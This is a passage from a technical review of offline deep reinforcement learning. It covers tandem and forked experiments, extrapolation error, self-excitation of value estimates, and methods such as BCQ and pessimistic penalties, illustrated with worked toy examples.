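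Most of these changes do no harm. In Pong, where the active agent had arguably reached optimal play, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. Many actions in Atari games have the same long-term value, so a tiny change in an estimate can change which one is greedy. For the same reason, a 75% disagreement between two networks does not show that one of them plays badly. When Schaul and colleagues used a learning rule that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others, the greedy action changed much less often.

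They also found that deeper networks change their greedy actions more, and they compare this to the earlier tandem results. This supports the main text's claim about depth. But they found more change in wider networks too, whereas according to the main text, width narrows the tandem gap. These findings don't contradict each other, because greedy actions can change often without the policy getting worse. Still, the result for wider networks makes it harder to explain the effect of width by reduced generalisation.

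The rapid changes also broaden the data. While an active network is training, its preferred action in a given state keeps changing, so the buffer collects many different actions even if ε is small. Once the network is frozen, the agent takes other actions only through ε-greedy random moves. With ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, it takes each non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits to a state.

### Tandem experiments since 2021

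Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found a similar drop in performance in groups of networks that pool their data. Each of their ten networks trained on all the data but generated only a tenth of it, and in most of the 55 Atari games they tested, a typical member played worse than a single network trained alone. To find out why, they ran a tandem experiment in which the passive network played 10% of the training episodes. The passive network did much worse, even though both networks drew the same batches from one buffer.

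The two networks had the same data, and so the same coverage of states and actions, but differed in how much of it came from their own policies. A dataset may thus be adequate for the policy that produced most of it but not for another, because each policy needs examples of the actions it wrongly prefers. This is a narrower sense of missing data than in the chain problem of Xiao and colleagues, where the fixed policy almost never reaches the reward.

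Lin and colleagues also tried sharing layers among the ten networks in four Atari games. The networks played better as they shared more layers. Sharing made their policies more alike, so each network's data came from policies closer to its own. Lin and colleagues suspect that it also gave the networks better internal features, because the shared layers had to serve several value functions. They therefore gave each network extra outputs that learned the value functions of the other nine, which reduced the loss in performance in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Better features might also explain part of the benefit of shared layers in the original tandem experiment, where the passive network received layers that the active network had trained with its own corrections.

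The effect also occurs in methods that do not learn a Q-function. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied DreamerV3 in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. This agent trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and the reward, and learns its policy in rollouts that the world model generates. Across 31 tasks in robot control and simple games, tandem agents generally did worse than the active agents whose data they shared. The value network in these agents rates states, not actions, so the agents rely on the world model to predict the effect of an untried action. The policy can learn to exploit wrong predictions, which then leads it into unfamiliar states in real play.

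To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. The tandem agent then did nearly as well as the active one in a task with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, but still did significantly worse in a task with a four-legged robot. Errors in the world model therefore explain only part of the shortfall, and the share varies by task. Even small differences in the tandem agent's initial weights were enough to degrade its performance, whereas image classifiers trained on the same data from different starting weights typically perform about equally well. Chen and colleagues attribute this contrast to the fact that a policy, unlike a classifier, determines which inputs it will be tested on.

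### The instability conjecture

Ostrovski and colleagues tentatively conjectured from their forked experiments that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. They copied the agent after 25, 50 or 100 of the 200 iterations, then trained the copies either on fresh data from the frozen policy or on the frozen contents of the replay buffer. Play deteriorated in both cases in all but the easiest games, though more slowly with the buffer, which holds data from many versions of the policy.

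Ostrovski and colleagues describe a different instability from the runaway growth in van Hasselt and colleagues' one-weight example, where bootstrapping raises its own targets during training. They argue that the estimates can fit the recorded data well, and that the trouble starts when the policy acts on small errors and reaches states that the data barely cover. They compare this to overfitting, with the network exploiting gaps in the data as it trains indefinitely on the same data. In ordinary online learning, the network's own play fills those gaps, and they regard a moderate amount of such experience as mostly necessary for stable learning.

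The conjecture is hard to refute because it covers only *almost* any distribution. Ostrovski and colleagues also limit it to training without strong explicit regularisation, such as a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, and without some additional built-in bias. A clear test would use a fixed dataset that covers every action in all the states that matter. Their own fixed datasets all came from an agent's play, and the collapse was milder when the frozen policy made more random moves. Chen and colleagues report one exception, although for a different kind of agent. In the MinAtar version of Space Invaders, a passive agent given the active agent's whole record from the start solved the task and learned faster than the active agent had.

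The 2021 experiments also did not measure over-generalisation directly. Ostrovski and colleagues compared scores and estimated values, and inferred the cause from what made the gap larger or smaller. A direct test would have tracked a rare action's estimated value and checked whether updates on common actions moved it away from its true value. The paper suggests measuring gradient interference, as Bengio, Pineau and Precup did in 2020, but leaves this to future work. Later studies made direct measurements in offline learning. For example, *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) tracks the kernel's measure of similarity between inputs throughout training on two tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets.

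## The view that bootstrapping is the cause

A wrong estimate for an action that nobody takes does no harm by itself. Researchers who blame bootstrapping argue that the harm starts when the estimate enters a training target, because training then copies the error into the values of well-covered actions. Fujimoto and colleagues included this step in their original definition of extrapolation error, which they described as an error that enters during an update when the target relies on a next-state action that is missing or rare in the dataset.

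### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose a network trained on the thousand perfect walks along the cliff edge has the correct values for all 13 recorded moves. Moving right at E is worth −2. The data contain no move up at E, and the network estimates its value at 3, but the true value is −4. The target for the move into E uses the highest value at E, so it rises from −3 to −1 + 3 = 2. The network has a thousand examples of this move and fits the wrong target closely. The move before it then gets a target of 1 instead of −4. If the estimate for moving up stays at 3, the error spreads back to the start, where the estimate settles at −8 instead of −13. The estimates for 11 of the 13 recorded moves are then 5 too high, and the training error is zero.

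If the network had valued the move up at −11, which is just as far from the truth, the maximum would not have selected it. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation errors need not be positive on average, but that maximisation turns them into a lasting upward bias. Suppose every state has four actions, all worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below its target. The errors average zero, but the highest of the four estimates is too high in 15 cases out of 16, and by 0.875 on average. With γ = 0.99 and the same bias in every later state, the targets drift up to about 87.

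An agent that collects its own data would soon correct its mistake at E. Its greedy policy goes up, receives a reward of −1 and reaches a square with a value of −3, so the target is −4. With a step size of 0.1, a tabular agent needs 12 of these visits to lower the estimate from 3 to below −2, after which it turns right again. The over-estimate may even be useful, because it leads the agent to try something unfamiliar. A learner that has only the recorded walks cannot correct the estimate this way.

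For the same reason, target networks can do less offline. Achiam and colleagues speculate that slower-moving targets help because they leave time for bad updates to average out, or for the agent to collect the missing data. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't collect more data, so only the averaging is possible.

In the two-state example, the recorded actions alternate between a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The kernel-based method's targets use only recorded actions, so with γ = 0.99 the values of the two recorded pairs converge to the correct 50.25 and 49.75. The method also assigns 50.25 to the rewarding action in the second state, so the greedy policy wrongly chooses it there. If the targets took the maximum over all actions, they would include a reward of 1 at every step, and the estimates for the recorded pairs would rise to 100 and 99. Bootstrapping from the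 unrecorded pair therefore roughly doubles the estimates for the recorded pairs, but the policy is wrong even without it.

### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They used DDPG, the actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues, to train a new agent entirely on another agent's data, which they produced in three ways.

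For the *final buffer* dataset, they trained a DDPG agent for a million steps, added random noise to its actions (standard deviation 0.5) and kept every transition, so that the data would cover many states and actions. For the *concurrent* dataset, they trained two agents at the same time for a million steps. One acted, with less noise (0.1), and both learned from its replay buffer. For the *imitation* dataset, they trained 15 agents, chose the five best as experts and had each record a million transitions. To check the new agent's value estimates, they sampled 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran the agent's current policy from each to the end of the episode, and computed the discounted return.

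In all three tests, the new agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data. In the concurrent test, the gap appeared in every trial. Both agents learned from the same buffer, but the new agent's value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed very stable. With the final buffer, the new agent's estimates were very unstable even though the data was varied. On the imitation data, the new agent quickly switched to actions that the expert did not take, its estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn.

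Fujimoto and colleagues name three sources of extrapolation error: absent data, model bias and training mismatch. Model bias can hardly matter in Hopper, because the physics is deterministic. Re-weighting the loss towards the current policy's actions would reduce the training mismatch, but it can't help with actions that are missing from the batch.

All the DDPG agents in these tests used bootstrapping, so the results don't show what would have happened without it. A smaller experiment shows that bootstrapping is not always harmful. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of entirely random actions in two easy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Ordinary DDPG learned both tasks from these data. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that random actions cover enough of such small problems.

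### Self-excitation

In the cliff example, the wrong estimate at E stayed fixed while the error spread. In a network, the estimate itself can also grow through the feedback loop that Achiam and colleagues described, in which higher estimates and higher targets raise each other. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) calls this loop *self-excitation* and derives a condition for it.

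Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the recorded state-action pairs. For each $x_i$, let $x_i^*$ be the pair that consists of the next state and the greedy action there, which may be missing from the data. The error at $x_i$ is

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q(x_i^*) - Q(x_i)$$

One small training step on all the recorded pairs changes the prediction at any pair $y$ by $\alpha \sum_j k(y,x_j)\,\delta_j$. This applies to $x_i$, whose prediction should move towards its target. It also applies to $x_i^*$, whose prediction is part of the target. The new error is therefore

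$$\delta_i' = \delta_i + \alpha \sum_j \big(\gamma\,k(x_i^*,x_j) - k(x_i,x_j)\big)\,\delta_j$$

Writing $X$ for all the recorded pairs and $X^*$ for all the next pairs gives

$$\delta' = (I + \alpha A)\,\delta, \qquad A = \gamma\,K(X^*,X) - K(X,X)$$

The matrix $A$ is the discount factor times the kernel between next and current pairs, minus the kernel among the current pairs. The first term measures how fast training moves the targets, and the second how fast it moves the predictions.

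With a single recorded pair, $A$ is a single number. For the robot's two pushes, the kernel entry is 1.2 between the next pair and the recorded one, and 1 for the recorded pair with itself. At γ = 0.99, $A$ is 0.99 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.188. Each step with α = 0.1 then makes the error 1.9% larger, so it has doubled after 38 steps. At γ = 0.8, $A$ is −0.04 and the error shrinks by 0.4% per step. The error changes from shrinking to growing at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In the one-weight example of van Hasselt and colleagues, where the entries are 2 and 1, the weight diverges for any γ above 1/2 if training updates only the first state.

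With many pairs, the *eigenvalues* of $A$ decide the outcome. An eigenvector of $A$ is a pattern of errors across the pairs that $A$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Each training step multiplies that pattern by 1 + αλ. If λ is positive, the pattern grows at every step, and it eventually outgrows all the patterns with smaller eigenvalues. (Some eigenvalues may be complex numbers, in which case the sign of the real part matters.)

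Pairs that are stable on their own can be unstable together. Suppose two recorded pairs each have a kernel entry of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and both lead to a next pair that has an entry of 0.9 with each of them. At γ = 0.99, either pair alone gives 0.891 − 1 = −0.109, so its error shrinks. For the two together,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.109 & 0.391 \\ 0.391 & -0.109 \end{pmatrix}$$

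The eigenvalues are 0.282 and −0.5. When both errors have the same sign, each update raises the other pair's target too, and the errors grow.

The formula shows that runaway error growth needs both bootstrapping and a network that generalises from the recorded pairs to the next ones. Without bootstrapping, γ = 0 and $A$ is $-K(X,X)$. Since $K(X,X)$ is a matrix of inner products, $A$ then has no positive eigenvalue and the errors cannot grow. They also cannot grow, whatever the discount factor, if training on the recorded pairs leaves the next pairs unchanged.

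Training can settle on wrong estimates even when the eigenvalue is negative. If the single pair in the earlier example, with γ = 0.8, earns a reward of 1 and the next pair is really worth 0, the correct value of the recorded pair is 1. If the network starts at zero and values the two pairs at $w$ and $1.2w$, training settles where $w = 1 + 0.8 \times 1.2w$, which gives $w = 25$. The training error falls to zero, but the estimate is 25 times the correct value.

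### Forecasts of collapse

The paper uses the largest eigenvalue of $A$ as a warning signal for divergence and tests it on D4RL tasks with a three-layer network. Across runs with different discount factors, those whose estimates eventually passed a million were the ones with a positive eigenvalue. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue rose to a large positive number, then exploded.

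The theory also gives the shape of the explosion. If the kernel stayed constant, the errors would grow exponentially, as they do in a linear function. In a network, however, the kernel grows with the weights. Multiplying every weight of a network with $L$ layers by $c$ multiplies its outputs by about $c^L$ and its kernel entries by about $c^{2(L-1)}$. With two layers, both factors are $c^2$, so the growth rate of the error is proportional to the error itself:

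$$\frac{du}{dt} = C\,u^2$$

Here $u$ is the size of the error and $C$ is a constant. The solution reaches infinity after a finite number of steps, and until then $1/u$ falls linearly.

To test this, the researchers built a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane and every reward is zero, so every true value is also zero. They trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent on 100 random state-action pairs. Between steps 450 and 500, $1/u$ fitted the line 0.87 − 0.00144*t*, which reaches zero at about step 605. When they continued training, the network's estimates and weights stopped being valid numbers at that step.

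Most practitioners use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. When the gradients keep pointing in the same direction, every weight moves by about the same amount per step, however large the gradients are. The weights then grow in proportion to the number of steps $t$, and the estimates of a network with $L$ layers grow as $t^L$. This predicts cubic growth for the three-layer networks on D4RL, and the measured estimates followed that curve.

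These forecasts assume a vanishingly small learning rate and no policy constraints or target networks, including slowly averaged ones. They also assume that the greedy action in each next state converges, and that the kernel converges up to a scale factor. The researchers saw both happen in their D4RL runs, where the greedy actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, but they write that they do not know why. They restrict the theory to offline learning because new data would disturb the kernel.

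Van Hasselt and colleagues tested agents that do collect new data, using 57 Atari games. They ran 336 combinations of settings on each game, three times each, and counted the runs in which an estimate passed 100, the highest possible value. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which takes its targets from the network being trained. It happened in 33% of runs when an older copy of the network chose the next action and the current network supplied its value. The runs in which the older copy supplied the value were the most stable. Adding up several observed rewards before bootstrapping also made such errors less common. Changing only the target therefore had a large effect on stability, which supports the bootstrapping view.

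However, the value estimates did not diverge to infinity in any run. Many rose above a million, but these usually fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second trainable parameter to the one-weight example. The values first seemed to diverge, then converged to zero. Positive feedback early in training therefore does not always lead to collapse, at least while new data keep arriving.

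### Keeping to recorded actions

If unfamiliar actions cause errors through the target, the learner can exclude them from it. A tabular learner can restrict the maximum to recorded actions, but in a task like Hopper hardly any action occurs twice. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to propose actions like those the data contain for a given state. Their method, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), draws ten proposals, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value, both when it computes targets and when it acts. It also trains two Q-networks and gives the lower of their estimates more weight in the target.

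BCQ matched or beat the policy that supplied the data in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. Simple imitation beat BCQ only on the expert data. In another test, the data came from an expert that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning and imitation did poorly. When Fujimoto and colleagues let BCQ adjust its proposed actions more on expert data, its performance fell and its estimates became less stable. This links the instability to unfamiliar actions, but BCQ restricts both the policy and the targets, so the test does not show how much each restriction contributes.

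The same problem occurs with discrete actions and much more data. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) recorded 10 million Atari transitions from one partly trained agent, which chose 20% of its moves at random in most episodes. Standard off-policy methods trained on these data did worse than the agent that had produced them. The version of BCQ for discrete actions trains a network to imitate the data and excludes any action whose predicted probability is below a set fraction, such as 0.3, of the most likely action's. It matched or outperformed the recording agent playing without random moves.

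Other methods let the policy choose any action but add a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy. The strength of the penalty is hard to set, as *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* shows on a maze task whose dataset contains many poor routes. With a weak penalty, the agent scored fairly well at first, but then its estimates diverged and its score dropped to zero. With a penalty 20 times as strong, it never got out of the maze, because it stayed too close to the poor routes.

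These penalties can also fail when data are scarce. Researchers kept a random 1% of the transitions from nine robot-control datasets and trained several popular offline methods on them. The value estimates diverged with every method, including those designed to prevent divergence. In such a sample, the transition that follows a given one is present only one time in 100, so training rarely corrects the next state's value directly, even for the action that the behaviour policy took.

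### Penalising unfamiliar actions

A learner can also lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions so that the maximum does not select them, an approach known as *pessimism*. Conservative Q-learning does this by adding a loss term that lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises those of recorded actions. Another method trains many Q-networks from different random starting weights and uses the lowest of their estimates for each action. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so taking the lowest estimate reduces the values of unfamiliar actions most.

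Disagreement between networks is an imperfect guide, though. Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of four and ten Q-networks on the expert Hopper data, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

Work from 2026 mostly concerns what form pessimism should take. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) change the action used in the target. They move the policy's own action a short distance towards actions with a high lower bound on their value, which is the smaller of two Q-networks' estimates. The distance shrinks to zero during training. They report that this improved two existing offline methods on D4RL. Their convergence proof covers the targets but not how a network's updates spread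 to other state-action pairs, so it does not rule out self-excitation.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise taking the lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. The lowest estimates are both 0, so a policy that picks each action half the time is valued at 0, although both networks value it at 5. They instead look for the worst case within a set of plausible value vectors, each covering all the actions. Their most successful sets were ellipsoids, which reflect how the estimates for different actions vary together.

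The gains were largest when data were scarce. On a simulated moon landing with 1,000 transitions, the separate minimum scored 69 and the ellipsoid scored 97, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a reference policy. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98 and 104. In small tabular tasks, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the networks did better than one that covered all of them, probably because it left out extreme estimates.

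Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of a penalty on action values matters more than its size when an agent must handle situations it has not trained on. They used a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder can sit anywhere on the circle, but the networks trained with it in only four positions, 90 degrees apart. The task looks the same from every side, so a penalty is *symmetric* if it lowers an action's value equally in all four positions, and asymmetric otherwise. They trained networks to reproduce values with each kind of penalty and tested them with the shoulder in new positions, where the highest possible score was about 1.

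| Largest penalty | Test score, symmetric | Test score, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, a symmetric penalty can be arbitrarily large without harming the policy in new positions, provided the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others. In some problems, a much milder asymmetric penalty is certain to give a worse policy.

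In offline learning, gaps in the data determine the pattern of the penalty, and these gaps are unlikely to be symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried a standard offline method on data from a single shoulder position and added a loss term that made the policy network give the same output for rotated versions of a state. With data from a mediocre policy, the added term raised the test score from 0.32 to 0.85, while adding rotated copies of the data raised it only to 0.61. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and they tested it only on this task.

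## Whether the failure occurs without bootstrapping

Pessimistic methods try to make bootstrapping safer, but removing it tests more directly whether it causes the failure. If it does, a passive network that does not help compute its own targets should learn to play about as well as the active one. If over-generalisation is the cause, updates on common actions will still change the estimates for rare ones, and the greedy policy will still choose badly, even if the estimates no longer grow out of control. If missing data are the cause, the passive network should also fail, because new targets do not add new records. The forked tandem helps to separate missing data from over-generalisation, because a lookup table that starts with good estimates should largely keep them.

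### Targets from the active network

Ostrovski and colleagues first changed where the passive network's targets came from. A tandem pair has four value functions: $Q_A$ and its target network $\bar Q_A$ on the active side, and $Q_P$ and $\bar Q_P$ on the passive side. In the Double-DQN target, either side can select the next action and either can supply its value, which gives four combinations.

| Picks the action | Supplies the value | Target for the passive network | Passive estimates compared with active ones |
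|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | $r + \gamma\,\bar Q_P(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_P(s',a'))$ | Higher |
| Passive | Active | $r + \gamma\,\bar Q_A(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_P(s',a'))$ | About equal |
| Active | Passive | $r + \gamma\,\bar Q_P(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a'))$ | Lower |
| Active | Active | $r + \gamma\,\bar Q_A(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a'))$ | About equal |

The top row is the ordinary tandem experiment. In the bottom row, both networks train on the same batches with the same targets, which were good enough for the active network to learn to play well. The passive network's over-estimation disappeared, but its scores improved only a little, and it learned properly only in the easiest games, such as Pong, where wrong moves often do no harm. Bootstrapping therefore explains the inflated values but not most of the poor play.

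In the two-push robot example, networks with identical targets can make different choices. If the active network has weights (10, −24), which give both pushes their true values, its target for the moderate push is 10. A passive network that starts with zero weights and trains only on that correct target still learns to prefer the strong push.

### Regression on observed returns

Target swapping doesn't remove bootstrapping entirely, because the active network's targets still contain estimates. In the forked tandem experiments, Ostrovski and colleagues trained some copies of the active network with SARSA, which takes no maximum over actions, and others by regression on Monte Carlo returns, which removes both the maximum and bootstrapping.

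Both methods estimate the value of the frozen policy from that policy's own data, which should be an easy case. If the estimates were exact, acting greedily on them would do at least as well as the frozen policy, by the policy improvement theorem. The error on the observed returns fell, but the copies' performance collapsed as badly as it had with Q-learning. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to large errors on actions that the frozen policy rarely took, some of which the copies over-estimated.

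The average error can be low despite such mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, the 17 non-greedy actions make up about 0.9% of the data. If their estimates were all off by 10 and the greedy action's estimate were exact, the average error would be about 0.09.

One objection is that the copy's weights had specialised in playing the game and were a poor starting point for predicting returns. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a freshly initialised network. The new network reduced the error about as well as the copy had, but never played better than chance.

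This may be partly because a network can predict returns well even if its predictions barely depend on the action. One move seldom changes the return in an Atari game by much, whereas returns differ a lot between states. A network that gave all 18 actions the same value in each state could have a low error but give no basis for choosing between them. That would be an extreme form of over-generalisation, though noise in the returns also makes small differences between actions hard to learn.

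The result also weakens a common explanation that deep Q-learning works because it approximates *policy iteration*, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and acting greedily on the estimates. Here the estimation step did well on its training objective, but the greedy step still made the policy much worse. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the data should overlap with what the new policy will do, and that data from the policy under evaluation are not enough.

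### Targets for every action

Training the passive network to reproduce all of the active network's outputs, a form of *distillation*, closed far more of the gap than target swapping did. The recorded states were the same, so the improvement can't have come from seeing more of them. In a game with 18 actions, each state had 18 targets instead of one.

Distillation also differs from ordinary training in that its targets contain no noise from the game and a network of the same design can represent them exactly. But training the passive network on the active network's targets for the recorded actions alone hardly improved its scores. The gain therefore most likely comes from the targets for the other actions.

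Two changes to the data suggest that the gap between the active and passive networks depends partly on how often non-greedy actions are recorded. When the active agent made more random moves, which added more of these actions to the data, the passive network's score rose as a share of the active one's. Ostrovski and colleagues also used a version of Atari with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous move. This makes the outcomes more random but doesn't add new choices to the record, and it made little difference to the gap.

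Missing states may still matter in the games where distillation left a gap. The passive network has no targets for states outside the active network's experience, so a small error in ranking actions that leads to such states can substantially reduce its score, even if it has learned every action value in the recorded states fairly well.

### The 2022 repeat

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, including Ostrovski, repeated the forked experiment in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022). They copied an Atari agent after 50 million frames and compared three ways of training the copy on data from the frozen original: Q-learning, a SARSA-style method called *behaviour value estimation*, and regression on Monte Carlo returns.

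Play got worse with all three, but on most games the decline was smaller without Q-learning, whereas Ostrovski and colleagues had described the collapse without it as equally catastrophic. The failure occurred without bootstrapping in both studies, but the later results suggest that bootstrapping has a larger effect on its severity than the earlier ones did. The last hidden layer's features became more varied in the copies trained without Q-learning, so a loss of variety there can't explain their decline.

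### Diverging values and wrong rankings

These experiments involve two kinds of failure that discussions of offline learning often conflate. One is *value divergence*, where the estimates grow without limit, and the other is *wrong ranking*, where a poor action has the highest estimate. If the robot's network valued the moderate push at 1,000 and the strong push at 900, both estimates would be far too high, but the greedy policy would still choose correctly. If it valued the moderate push at 10 and the strong push at 12, the errors would be much smaller, but the policy would choose the wrong push.

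Divergence needs bootstrapping, because the self-excitation loop cannot occur when the targets are fixed. A network can still rank actions wrongly without bootstrapping if it spreads values to actions whose own data are too scarce to correct them. Bootstrapping can make the ranking worse by adding errors to the values of some actions and not others.

Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, trained agents offline on a public collection of recorded Atari play. Behaviour value estimation, with actions chosen greedily during play, over-estimated far less than Double-DQN, but on the full data the two methods had similar median scores across nine games. Behaviour value estimation did considerably better only when the dataset was reduced, which made Double-DQN's over-estimation much worse.

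The largest gain came from an extra loss term that acts on the ranking. For a recorded action $a_t$ in state $s$, it adds

$$w(s)\sum_{i\neq t}\max\big(Q(s,a_i)-Q(s,a_t)+\nu,\;0\big)^2$$

This term penalises any other action whose estimate is not at least a margin ν below the recorded action's. With the paper's margin of 0.05 and $w = 1$, estimates of 10 for the recorded moderate push and 12 for the strong push give a penalty of about 4.2, while estimates of 1,000 and 900 give none. The weight $w(s)$ is larger when the rest of the episode went well, so the term doesn't favour an action merely because it is common. The term improved both Q-learning and behaviour value estimation.

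It also pushes the policy towards imitating successful episodes, which could explain some of the gain. Imitation is unlikely to explain all of it, because agents that only imitated the high-scoring episodes did considerably worse than behaviour value estimation without the extra term.

Removing bootstrapping was not a remedy in this study either. Regression on Monte Carlo returns did poorly on the same nine games.

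### Other kinds of task

Most of these tests used a few Atari games, with at most 18 actions and a separate network output for each action. Tandem experiments outside Atari have usually kept bootstrapping. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated robot tasks when the passive agent generated a tenth of the data, and Chen and colleagues found one with learned world models, but neither result shows whether the gap occurs without bootstrapping.

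Offline results on robot control look more favourable to the bootstrapping view. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the behaviour policy's Q-function on D4RL data, bootstrapping only from that policy's actions. They then improved the policy once, with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, and compared this with the usual approach of alternating many small updates to the Q-function and the policy. On data from a partly trained Hopper policy, the single improvement scored 83 and the alternating method 54, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On random data from a simulated running robot, the alternating method scored higher, 16 against 7.

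This is consistent with the collapse of the SARSA-trained copies in Atari. Those copies could choose any action, including ones with badly wrong estimates, whereas the penalty kept the robot's policy close to actions the data covered.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the weakness of the alternating method by treating the error at each state-action pair as a false reward. The estimated value of a policy is then its true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along its path. Each improvement shifts the policy towards pairs with positive errors, and the next round of training on the same data propagates those errors. To test this, they took policies from different stages of training and fitted Q-functions to them from scratch on independent data. These estimates lacked the upward bias, which had come from reusing the same data and estimates. Their squared error still tended to grow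 as the policies moved away from the behaviour policy, because unfamiliar actions made the estimates inaccurate even without the bias.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, studied problems in which each decision stands alone, so there is no future value to estimate. They found that networks with more than enough capacity to fit the data generalised well when they learned action values by regression, much as in ordinary supervised learning. A wrong choice in these problems has no effect on the next situation, whereas in Atari it can lead the agent into states it has never seen.

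The closest later test without bootstrapping uses language models. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with 770 million parameters to favour the better of two responses to a prompt. In the online version, the model generated the responses as it trained, and a separate preference model judged them. Tang and colleagues saved the 4,000 batches from this run, shuffled them, and trained another copy of the starting model on them. Neither version used a value function, so neither involved bootstrapping.

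If Tang and colleagues had kept the original order, the copy would have repeated the online run almost exactly. With the order shuffled, it did little better than a model trained on an ordinary fixed dataset, except probably on Chat Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons, where it came much closer to the online model. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more reduced performance sharply. They infer that the model learns best from responses close to those it would currently produce.

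Like the Atari copies, their offline models fit the data better than their performance would suggest. Models trained on the fixed dataset picked the better response in each pair 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did so at most 50% of the time but wrote better responses. The parallel is limited because these models have no action values to over-generalise, and because the shuffled copy differed from the online model only in the order of its data.

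## Whether more training or more data removes the error

A learner that fits its data well but acts badly can be given more updates on the same records, more records from the same policy, or records from other policies that try different actions. If the values are stored in a table, enough updates make every recorded entry converge, and enough records from a policy that sometimes tries every action fill in the missing entries. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that a network's errors on rare state-action pairs can persist despite both, even with infinitely many samples. The robot with two pushes shows when this can happen.

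### Two pushes with 1% coverage

Suppose the strong push makes up 1% of the robot's data. Its target is 0 and the moderate push's target is 10. Training starts from the weights (10, 0), which value the moderate push at 10 and the strong push at 12. The speed of learning depends on a matrix that averages, over the data, the products of each push's features:

$$H = 0.99\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1.44&0.6\\0.6&0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.0044&0.006\\0.006&0.0025\end{pmatrix}$$

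An average update multiplies the error along each eigenvector of $H$ by 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are about 1.004 and 0.0025. With α = 0.1, the error along the first eigenvector shrinks by a tenth per update and soon disappears. The error along the second, which is almost entirely an error in the second weight, shrinks by only 0.025% per update. If the values were stored in a table, the strong push's error would shrink by 0.1% per update, because its eigenvalue would equal its share of the data, 0.01.

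The network learns more slowly because updates on the moderate push undo most of each correction. Only the correction to the second weight remains, since the moderate push doesn't use that weight. The strong push's second feature is 0.5, so the rate of correction is about 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. If that feature were 0.05, the two pushes would have nearly identical features and the rate would be a hundred times lower.

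| Learner | Final estimates (moderate, strong) | Updates until the greedy choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10, 0 | about 180 |
| Two weights, second feature 0.5 | 10, 0 | about 730 |
| Two weights, second feature 0.05 | 10, 0 | about 73,000 |
| One weight | 9.86, 11.83 | never |
| Two weights, no strong push in the data | 10, 12 | never |

With two weights, the error eventually disappears if the data include any examples of the strong push. But a run stopped after 50,000 updates would not show whether the correction was slow or not happening at all.

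Broader data would not correct the one-weight function's error, because the function always values the strong push at 1.2 times the moderate one. If each push made up half the data, the function would settle at 4.10 for the moderate push and 4.92 for the strong one, and would still choose the strong push.

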